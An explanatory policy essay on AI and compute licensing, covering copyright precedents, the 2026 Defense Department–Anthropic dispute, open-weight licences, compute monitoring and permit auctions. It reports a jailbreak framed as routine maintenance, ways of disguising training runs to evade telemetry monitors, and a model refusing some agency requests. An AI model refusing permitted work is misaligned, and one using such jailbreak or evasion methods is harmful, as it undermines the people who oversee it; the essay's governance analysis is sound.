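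The share *s* also varies by type of harm. Revocation might halve the harm from fraud but do nothing about an epidemic. The earlier version of the example had three ordinary harmful uses, each causing 2 units of harm, and one use with a 1% chance of a disaster causing 10,000. If revocation halves the ordinary harm but cannot prevent the disaster, the flexible licence scores −67, little better than its −70 without revocation. A flexible licence that bars the dangerous domain, and so excludes 6 good uses, scores +27. The narrow licence scores +24 if amendment recovers two thirds of the value. These last two scores are close enough that the speed of approval could determine which licence is better.

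### When a court has to read an old licence

A licence may contain none of these tools, or the parties may disagree about what it covers. Copyright owners and their licensees have often faced this problem, because contracts for books, music and films outlast the technology of their day.

In 1939 Igor Stravinsky allowed Disney to use *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia* for $6,000. Disney released the film on video in 1991, and the music publisher Boosey & Hawkes, which had acquired Stravinsky's rights, sued. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), a federal appeals court in New York held that the licence extended to video, because it covered use in a motion picture and a film on videocassette is still a motion picture. The court refused to favour either owners or licensees. It reasoned that if the ordinary meaning of the words covered the new use, the party who wanted an exception should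 have written one in. The judges also noted that in 1939 people could already foresee a home market for films.

*Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001) reached the opposite result. Random House held the right to publish works by Kurt Vonnegut, William Styron and Robert Parker "in book form". Rosetta, a start-up, then bought the electronic rights from the authors. A federal judge in New York refused to stop Rosetta from selling the e-books while the case continued. He thought that "in book form" did not naturally include digital text, especially since the contracts listed other formats, such as book-club editions, separately. He also doubted that an established publisher was more likely than a start-up to develop the new technology. An appeals court upheld the preliminary ruling the next year, and the parties later settled.

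The courts in both cases started from the wording. Disney's licence covered a broad category that included the new format, while Random House's covered only one item from a longer list, so the authors kept the rest. If AI licences were read in a similar way, a company licensed for "medical research" would have a fair claim to use a model to run laboratory robots. The claim would be weak for a company licensed for "summarising medical papers" under a contract that priced other research functions separately.

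Going to court is an acceptable way to settle disputes about money. E-books put nobody in danger, and Disney could have paid Stravinsky's publisher after the trial if it had lost. But if a court takes two years to decide whether a licence covers a new cyber tool, someone may have used the tool long before the ruling. The judge in the e-book case also asked who was likely to develop a new format, which is an investment question much like Grossman and Hart's. If the format had been dangerous, he would have needed to ask who was likely to prevent the harm.

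### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The most important dispute so far over the uses of a licensed AI model began with a contract that already forbade two uses. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the department's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and strike a target by itself.

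The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted these terms for a time. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing putting Claude on a new platform, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to it and its contractors "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

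At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on March 3.

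OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at about the same time. Under the published wording, the department may use the models for all lawful purposes, and the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The two also reportedly agreed on a technical "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

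Both companies' terms ruled out some use of autonomous weapons. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in place if the department had changed its own policy, while OpenAI's applies only as long as some law or policy requires human control. The department can revise its directive on autonomous weapons itself, although it must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. OpenAI's term on weapons therefore leaves much of the residual right with the department.

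Two incidents made the department doubt how Anthropic would behave in an unforeseen case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, described one in a court declaration. He stated that on December 4 Anthropic's leaders had outlined a procedure for exceptions, under which officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. He had called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain" in an earlier memo. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

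If Michael's account is right, Anthropic was offering a fast route to approval, which is normally a concession. But an officer facing incoming missiles has no time to phone the company. The parties could have agreed in advance on a narrow emergency exception, with a review afterwards. This would have let the department act first while still letting Anthropic object to the next use.

In the second incident, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation already under way, and the department took this as a challenge. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the department unsure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended". But the record before Judge Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about the model's reliability,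 the law or the ethics of the operation, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had told it, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection. The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic would have stopped anything, but it does show that a question about an unclear term can easily alarm a customer whose soldiers depend on the answer.

### Who should decide disputed uses?

The department's best argument is that voters and Congress can hold the government, but not a software supplier, to account for military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects more soberly to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders cannot plan around their equipment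 if an outside company may later decide that a plan breaks its terms.

The theory of incomplete contracts lends this some support. The department spends heavily to build a model into its systems and train people to use it, and much of that money is wasted if the supplier later withholds permission. Government lawyers added that testing alone can't solve the problem. At a hearing in July, they described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department has trouble evaluating them, as Fortune (2026) reports.

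That last claim can also support Anthropic, because if outsiders struggle to understand a model, the company that trained it probably knows best where it fails. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and presented the restrictions as a judgement about the model rather than about military strategy. A supplier could reasonably refuse to sell a safety-critical product for a use in which it had never worked properly.

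An unforeseen use is often lawful only because nobody has yet made a rule about it. Anthropic argued that surveillance law was out of date because legislators had not written it with AI in mind. An agency may lawfully buy a commercial database of people's movements. Following thousands of those people once took many analysts, but a model could do it in an afternoon. "All lawful uses" would allow this until Congress or the courts intervened, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models.

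The department should decide whether to carry out a particular operation, and Anthropic should be free to decide what it is willing to sell. A company that wanted to approve each strike would be asking for too much. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Judge Lin agreed that the department could choose any vendor it wanted. If the parties could not agree on two terms, ending the contract would have let each side make its own decision. The dispute reached the courts because the designation went further.

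### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them separately. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. One of her reasons was that the department kept negotiating after the designation, with Michael writing to Amodei on March 4 that "we are very close here".

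The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second law on September 25 by two votes to one. This statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives do not matter (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

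The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), it pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the department acted only after the company refused a contract term. The two courts therefore disagreed about the cause of the same few days' events in February.

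The majority's reasoning on manipulation fits the facts of the dispute poorly. The two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop were contractual promises. Judge Lin found that the company could not enforce them by technical means, see the department's prompts or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The majority relied partly on the model's own refusals. In 2025, for example, Claude had declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The department had some reason to worry, because a model trained to refuse some requests could still refuse an unexpected one in the middle of an operation. But the same would be true of other developers' models, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was inherently no riskier than any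 other opaque model.

If the ruling stands, a developer that builds use restrictions into a model takes a legal risk when it sells to the federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies could use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October 20 brief that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

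In late November 2026 the case was still open. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a prediction. Meanwhile, Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocked the designation under the first law, but the designation under the second law remained in force.

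### Licences that travel with the weights

Anthropic and the department could negotiate, but a developer that publishes a model's weights offers the same terms to everyone and may never learn who accepted them. Some developers still try to restrict use, and the best-known standard terms for doing so are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). The BigScience research project released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL licence in July 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was released under a closely related licence the following month.

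These licences allow every use outside a list of barred ones, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version has to impose the same restrictions. The lists include obvious abuses, such as exploiting children, but also giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. A ban on medical advice made sense for the models of 2022, which often invented facts. But a doctor who built a reliable X-ray tool on a modified version of one of these models would still break the licence. A list of barred uses can become too strict when models improve unexpectedly, as well as too loose when new abuses appear.

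The Stable Diffusion licence makes some provision for unforeseen uses. Users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, and the licensor reserves the right to restrict uses that break the terms, remotely if necessary. Such a clause could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but it has little practical effect on a copy on a laptop with no internet connection.

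Meta took a different approach with Llama 2, released in 2023. Its licence refers to a separate acceptable use policy, which bars military uses and weapons development, among other things. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release also had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. That term restricts who may have the model and was presumably aimed at Meta's largest competitors.

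In November 2024 Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the ban on military uses. Meta had kept the residual right and used it in favour of customers it chose. A RAIL licensor could also make an exception, but its restrictions would still bind downstream users unless every intermediate developer relaxed its terms too.

Kate Downing, an open-source software lawyer, criticises this approach on her own site in *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"* (2023). One of her main complaints is that the RAIL licences are vague, so a company cannot be confident that it complies with restrictions that readers would interpret differently. Careful companies may avoid models under these licences even for harmless work. People who intend harm are unlikely to read the licence or worry about a lawsuit.

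Her objection is strongest against clauses about harm in general. A ban on "military use" has unclear edges, but most people could tell that it covers a missile. Even a clear ban may have a weak legal basis. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by an automated process. If it doesn't, the licensor has to rely mainly on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a user shares the weights without passing on the restrictions as required, the recipient may never have accepted any terms.

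## Can a licensor tell what the compute or the model is being used for?

Even a clear, legally sound restriction has little effect if the licensor can't tell when someone has broken it. Suppose a company rents 1,000 chips "to train a model that designs medicines". The cloud provider might want to check five things, each harder to establish than the one before: who the company is, how much computation it used, whether it trained a model or only ran one, whether the work concerned medicines, and what the company later did with the model.

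### Who the customer is

Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. The American government would set a threshold in total operations, initially about as many as were used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Providers would investigate only customers about to cross it.

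A customer would have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it). The provider would check these details against government registries and lists of restricted organisations. It would also ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. If the customer's usage stopped matching its stated purpose, the provider would review the customer again. It would also report customers who fitted a government-defined high-risk profile.

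The history of banking suggests that such a scheme needs enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Bank customers also became more evasive, for instance splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A compute customer could likewise spread its work across several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

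The Biden administration adopted part of the idea. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, drawing on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Customer checks have since returned through export law, in the H200 rule and the November 2026 rule on remote access. Both rules focus mainly on users linked to China and a few other countries, whereas Egan and Heim wanted checks on every customer above the threshold.

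### How much compute the customer used

Cloud providers charge by the hour, so they already record which chips a customer rents and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes these billing records as very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify.

The records give an upper limit on the size of any training run. At 16-bit precision, 1,000 H200s can perform roughly 10^18 operations per second, or at most 2.6 × 10^24 in 30 days. That is less than 3% of the 10^26 operations that triggered reporting under the Biden order. The provider can therefore use the invoice alone to rule out a 10^26-operation run on its own machines in that time. But the invoice doesn't show whether the customer trained one model or fifty, or left the chips idle for half the month.

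### Whether the customer trained a model

Training and inference differ in how much power a chip draws and how it uses its memory, because training involves extra steps. In inference, the chip answers a request by running data through the model, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights.

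In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise the largest training runs, because a frontier run at the time used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate and exchanged little data with the internet. But they warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari have since tested the idea on real chips in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They took nine readings per second that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 different workloads on nine types of chip and trained a program to recognise which ones were training AI models. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. When they disguised training in ways the program had not seen before, it still caught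 95.2% on average, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest cases, which they had designed using knowledge of how an earlier version of the program worked.

These results depend on readings that nobody has falsified. A cloud provider can take the readings itself, but a company that owns its chips also controls the software that reports them and could send false figures to a regulator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%, so hiding a large run could be expensive. But an inspector would need physical access to the chips, and probably a continuous presence on site.

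*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same kind of probe to check that a chip does only the work its operator declared in advance. The inspector records what that work looks like, and a monitor raises an alarm if the chip later does anything else. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. But if the operator tampers with the original recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

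Kimpson's monitor works like a narrow licence, because it flags anything outside the declaration. When he left one permitted type of work out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all work of that type. A company that tried a harmless new use would also be flagged and have to ask for a new recording. Rahman and Tajdari's program is closer to a flexible licence, since it checks only for one forbidden activity.

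False alarms could also become a burden at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, at a moment when the chip was idle. At that rate, 750 chips would produce about 2,000 a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and an inspector could filter out mistakes by combining signals from many chips. But Kimpson tested one chip running a small model, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in a full data centre.

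A term that allows inference but restricts training may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technical options, warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. Developers increasingly improve a model's results by giving it more computation while it answers, and a regulator that watched only for training would miss that gain in capability.

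### The task and the later use

A provider generally can't tell a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers can't check details such as the training data without seeing the customer's code or data, which they deliberately avoid inspecting. Egan and Heim likewise thought a customer's stated purpose would be difficult to verify in practice.

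More recently, Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identifies families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. However, it makes the work take between 13 and 54 times as long, which rules out continuous use. It might help with spot checks, for example on a data centre that claims the American exemption for recommender systems. Even a perfect version would identify only the type of model, so it might not be able to tell a chatbot that sells shoes from one that defrauds pensioners.

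Confidential computing might eventually help licensors check use. It runs a program in a sealed part of the chip that the cloud provider can't read, and the chip can issue a signed statement about which program ran. In principle, a customer could use that statement to prove that it trained only on approved data, without revealing the data. For now, providers mainly sell the technology to keep customers' work private, which can make checks harder.

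The provider has no record of what happens to a model after the customer downloads it. If the medicine company sells its model to an arms manufacturer, the licensor may learn of it from an audit, a former employee or a news report. The provider's earlier usage records can still help investigators trace a harmful model to whoever trained it, which Heim and colleagues consider one of the main reasons to keep them.

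### Enforcement inside the chip

A licensor loses most of its control when it sells a chip, and several proposals would restore some of it. The simplest is a chip that works only with a valid licence. The regulator would issue a digitally signed licence that allowed a particular chip to run until a set date or for a set number of operations. The chip's built-in software would check the signature and stop the chip when the licence ran out, and the owner would have to apply for another. A smuggled chip would therefore stop working when its licence expired, unless the smuggler could alter the software or forge a signature.

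This kind of licence limits who may use a chip and how much. It doesn't reveal what the chip computes, so an owner could switch a licensed chip from medicine to weapons, and the licence would be unaffected until someone told the regulator.

James Petrie and three colleagues described a more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in a 2025 report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, monitor its work and block anything that broke an agreed set of rules, which the parties could update later. The processor might limit the size of training runs, or prove to an inspector that certain operations had not taken place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the framework as "still in an early design stage".

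The verification methods that exist in 2026 mostly concern location. A trusted server can limit how far away a chip could be by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this check on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia also sells monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips. In late November the company announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to use the software to verify which chips they hold and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

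Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government of suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

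The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, claims that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

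The act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. That bill would bring the renewable chip licence into law.

### Checking requests to a model

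A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see much more than a cloud provider can, because it receives the text of every request. It can often tell what the task is, but it can't see why the user wants the answer.

A hospital technician might ask a model to compare a software update with the previous version and explain which flaw it fixes, to decide whether the update is urgent. A criminal who wants to break into hospitals that haven't installed the update might type the same words and need the same answer. The jailbreak behind the Fable 5 directive showed the same overlap, since it began with a request for ordinary maintenance.

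Automated screening alone can't resolve this, even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a developer receives a million cyber requests a day, 1,000 of them from attackers, and its screening program catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. The program would block 950 requests from attackers and 19,980 from honest users, so only about one blocked request in 22 would come from an attacker. A stricter setting would catch more attackers but also block more honest users.

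The developer can reduce these mistakes by checking accounts as well as requests. Verifying a user's identity, employer and authority to test a particular network provides evidence that no single request contains. Among vetted users, attackers might send only 100 of a million requests. The same screening program would then stop 95 hostile requests and still block about 20,000 honest ones. This is a good reason to relax the screening for these users, as trusted-access programmes do. The developer can also look for patterns across many requests. For example, it could call a penetration tester who has permission to test one bank but asks about forty others.

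Vetting can still fail if someone steals an approved account or an approved employee misuses one. It is hard to tell from published figures how often developers misjudge their users. OpenAI's test of its cyber tiers measured how many advanced requests each tier completed, not how many legitimate users its safeguards block. Developers could make their screening much easier to judge by reporting how many blocked users later proved legitimate.

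Screening also requires the developer to receive the requests. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Defense Department's prompts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, without any licensor seeing the requests. Wheeler's comparison with pirate radio applies most directly to these models. A cloud provider may notice that a customer is running a large model, but a small one can run on the user's own computer.

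### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

Customers have good reasons to resist these checks. Requests to a model can contain medical records, legal advice or unreleased software, and a developer that screens them for misuse could also keep them or hand them to a government. Penetration testers are especially exposed because their requests may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's systems, which a thief who broke into the developer's logs could use to choose targets.

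Billing and power data reveal less, but they could still show a competitor when a company began a major training run and how large it was. The largest cloud providers also build models, so a developer may not want its provider to study its usage closely. Detailed physical measurements can leak more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used such signals to recover a model's structure and weights. Their own method still worked after they discarded most of the detail in their recordings, so an inspector could collect less data, which might reduce this risk.

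Each of Rahman and Tajdari's readings protects privacy, as they argue, because it contains no code, weights or training data. But a regulator that collected the readings from every data centre in the country would have a detailed picture of who was building what. Limiting the checks to very large users, as Egan and Heim propose, would keep most people and companies out of that picture.

Foreign buyers also worry that the government checking a chip may be a rival. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund claims that location checks based on timed signals protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This is plausible for a check that reveals only a rough location. Even so, according to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products, which Nvidia denies having. A chip that needed regular permission from Washington would justify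 much greater suspicion, because American officials could shut down a foreign hospital's computers by refusing to renew it. Some buyers would probably choose less powerful chips to avoid that risk.

### Which terms a licensor can enforce now

The table applies these findings to several licence terms. Most of the terms come from rules and programmes in force in 2026, but the limit on training runs is hypothetical.

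| Licence term | Main evidence of a breach | Enforceable now? |
|---|---|---|
| **No large-scale rental to companies with a Chinese parent** | Identity and ownership records | Mostly, but shell companies can hide the real owner |
| **No more than a set amount of rented compute** | Billing records | Yes, if providers can recognise a customer that uses several of them |
| **No training run above 10^26 operations** | Billing records and patterns of chip use | Probably on rented clusters, less reliably on a company's own chips |
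| **Chips used exclusively for recommender systems** | Company reports, inspections of code | Only if inspectors get access |
| **No exploit-writing by ordinary users of a hosted model** | The text of requests | Largely, at the cost of blocking some honest users |
| **Penetration tests only with the target's permission** | Documents from the client, patterns of requests | Partly |
| **No military use of a model trained on the chips** | Audits, informants, public reports | Rarely |

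Limits on users and quantities are the easiest to enforce, especially when the licensor rents out the compute and can suspend an account. Broad restrictions on what the compute or model is used for are much harder to enforce. The H200 licence's ban on military use, for example, depends mainly on the applicant's own certification.

A licensor can better tell what a system is used for if it keeps more of it under its own control. It can offer a model through its own servers instead of handing over the weights, or rent out chips instead of selling them. If it has to hand over the weights or chips, it can require the right to inspect the buyer's premises and code. If the buyer refuses, perhaps to protect its trade secrets, the licensor should assume that it can't enforce a limit on purpose and decide whether it would grant the licence without one.

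## How would an auction of compute permits work?

A licensor that can't check what compute is used for can still limit how much each licensee uses. A government could do this by issuing permits that each allow the holder to use a set amount of compute for any lawful purpose. It would cap the total amount of compute, auction permits up to that cap and let holders trade them afterwards, as in the cap-and-trade schemes that several countries run for carbon emissions.

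No government sells compute permits yet, and regulators rarely use trading outside environmental and natural-resource law. *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) lists a few exceptions, including taxi licences, airport landing slots and liquor licences.

### From defining the unit to checking its use

The government first has to decide what a permit covers. If it covers operations, a developer with a permit for 10^24 FLOP uses it up by performing that many operations. If it covers chips, it could last as long as they do, and the owner may run them day and night. A permit could also cover electricity, which is easy to meter, but the same permit would then allow more computation each year as chips become more efficient.

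Next, the government sets a cap for a period such as a year. The cap has an effect only if it is lower than the amount of compute developers would otherwise have used. Developers plan data centres years ahead, so they would want to know the caps for later years.

The government then decides who may bid. It could admit only developers that meet a security standard. It could also limit the share of permits one company may hold, so that a rich developer can't buy them just to stop its rivals from training. The same rules have to apply to resale, or a barred company could buy permits from a winner.

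In a simple auction, each bidder states how many permits it wants and what it would pay for each. The government accepts the highest bids until it runs out of permits. Winners can sell permits later, for example if a project fails, and a public register records who holds them.

At the end of the period, each developer hands in enough permits to cover the compute it used, and the government checks the number against evidence such as cloud providers' billing records. The lower the chance of getting caught, the larger the fine for a shortfall has to be. If a permit costs $6 million and audits catch one cheat in ten, a fine of less than $60 million for each missing permit would make cheating profitable on average.

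### An auction with three developers

Suppose the government sells 100 permits, each covering one unit of compute. The table shows the most that developers A, B and C would pay for permission to use a unit, on top of the cost of the machines. They bid these amounts, and all winners pay the lowest accepted bid.

| | Units wanted | Value of one unit | Units obtained | Units obtained if A needs two permits per unit |
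|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40 | $10m | 40 | 5 |
| **B** | 50 | $8m | 50 | 50 |
| **C** | 40 | $6m | 10 | 40 |
| **Price per permit** | | | $6m | $5m |

If every unit takes one permit, A and B get everything they want and C gets the last 10 permits. C's bid of $6 million sets the price for everyone, and the government receives $600 million.

The assumption of truthful bids matters a lot here. A and B want only 90 permits between them, so C has no competition for the last 10. If C knew this, it could bid $1 million per permit and still win them, and the government's revenue would fall to $100 million. Real bidders don't know exactly what their rivals want, but an auction for frontier training would have few bidders, and they would probably know a lot about each other. With a minimum price of $4 million per permit, the government would raise at least $400 million if it sold every permit.

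The government could instead give permits away and rely on resale. If it gave all 100 to C, C would keep 10 and sell the other 90 to A and B, who value them more. Each developer would use the same amount of compute as after the auction, but C would collect at least $540 million that would otherwise have gone to the government. The FCC's free radio licences drew complaints about "giveaways" for the same reason.

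### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes requiring permits only for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by how much compute they use and by signs of what the models might be able to do, then cap the total compute available for them. The permits would also be "risk-weighted". Independent evaluations would inform a multiplier for each developer, so developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

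The last column of the table shows what happens when evaluators give A a risk weight of 2 and B and C a weight of 1. A unit of compute is still worth $10 million to A but now takes two permits, so A bids only $5 million per permit. B gets 50 permits and C gets 40. A buys the remaining 10, which cover 5 units of compute, and the price is $5 million per permit.

The weight cuts A's training by 35 units and increases C's by 30. The total value of the compute to the three developers falls from $860 million to $690 million. If only A's training is dangerous, the weight is worth this $170 million loss as long as the 35 units cut from A's training would have caused more than about $4.9 million of harm per unit on average.

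A now has a strong financial reason to become safer. With a weight of 2 it makes no profit, because its 5 units cost exactly what they are worth, whereas with a weight of 1 it would make $160 million on its 40 units. It would therefore be willing to spend up to $160 million on safeguards that brought its weight down to 1. Christoph sees this incentive for developers to invest in safety as the main attraction of the scheme. But A would be equally willing to spend the money on lobbying the evaluators or making its models look safer in tests.

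The evaluators also have to set the weights before the auction, because A can't work out its bid without knowing its own weight. As Belfield pointed out, developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so the evaluators would have to judge a developer mainly by its security, safeguards and earlier models. If they raised the weight during a training run, the developer would have to buy more permits or stop.

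Christoph would enforce the scheme through random audits and penalties that rise with repeated offences. He would spend some of the auction revenue on auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them. He also accepts that "compute is not harm" and wants separate rules for particular applications.

### Plan A's permits for chips and robots

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out a much larger scheme, called Plan A, which the group describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Governments confine AI-enabled industry to closely monitored economic zones and cap the production of compute and robots. They sell permits to build them "to the highest bidder" (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative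 AI*, 2026). Companies may trade the permits freely.

A company would need the permit to build the hardware, so it would not need a new one for each training run. Other parts of the plan would restrict what the hardware may do. AI would be widely used except in the riskiest areas, such as AI research, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI.

The scenario limits growth in compute and robot production to fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, give the limit as one doubling a year, apparently because they mean growth of the whole economy. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion "H100-equivalents", meaning chips with the combined processing power of 5 billion Nvidia H100s. At full speed, these chips could perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the Biden order, in about 20 seconds.

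A cap that allows a fourfold annual increase is not strict by recent standards. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for frontier models has been doubling every six months, which is the same rate. The cap becomes tight in the scenario because AI can by then do most jobs, so companies want far more chips and robots than they are allowed to build.

This demand makes the permits very expensive. A robot permit costs about $200,000, so 80 million would be worth $16 trillion, roughly half of current annual US GDP. The government pays the permit revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend", which reaches $45,000 a person in 2032. Split among 340 million Americans, $16 trillion is about $47,000 each, so the figures are at least consistent if the government sells all the robot permits in one year. It could collect that much again only if the permits expired or the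 cap kept growing.

Growiec and colleagues show that this arrangement is equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income. It would reduce income inequality, but a few owners would still own the machines. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax on capital, because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

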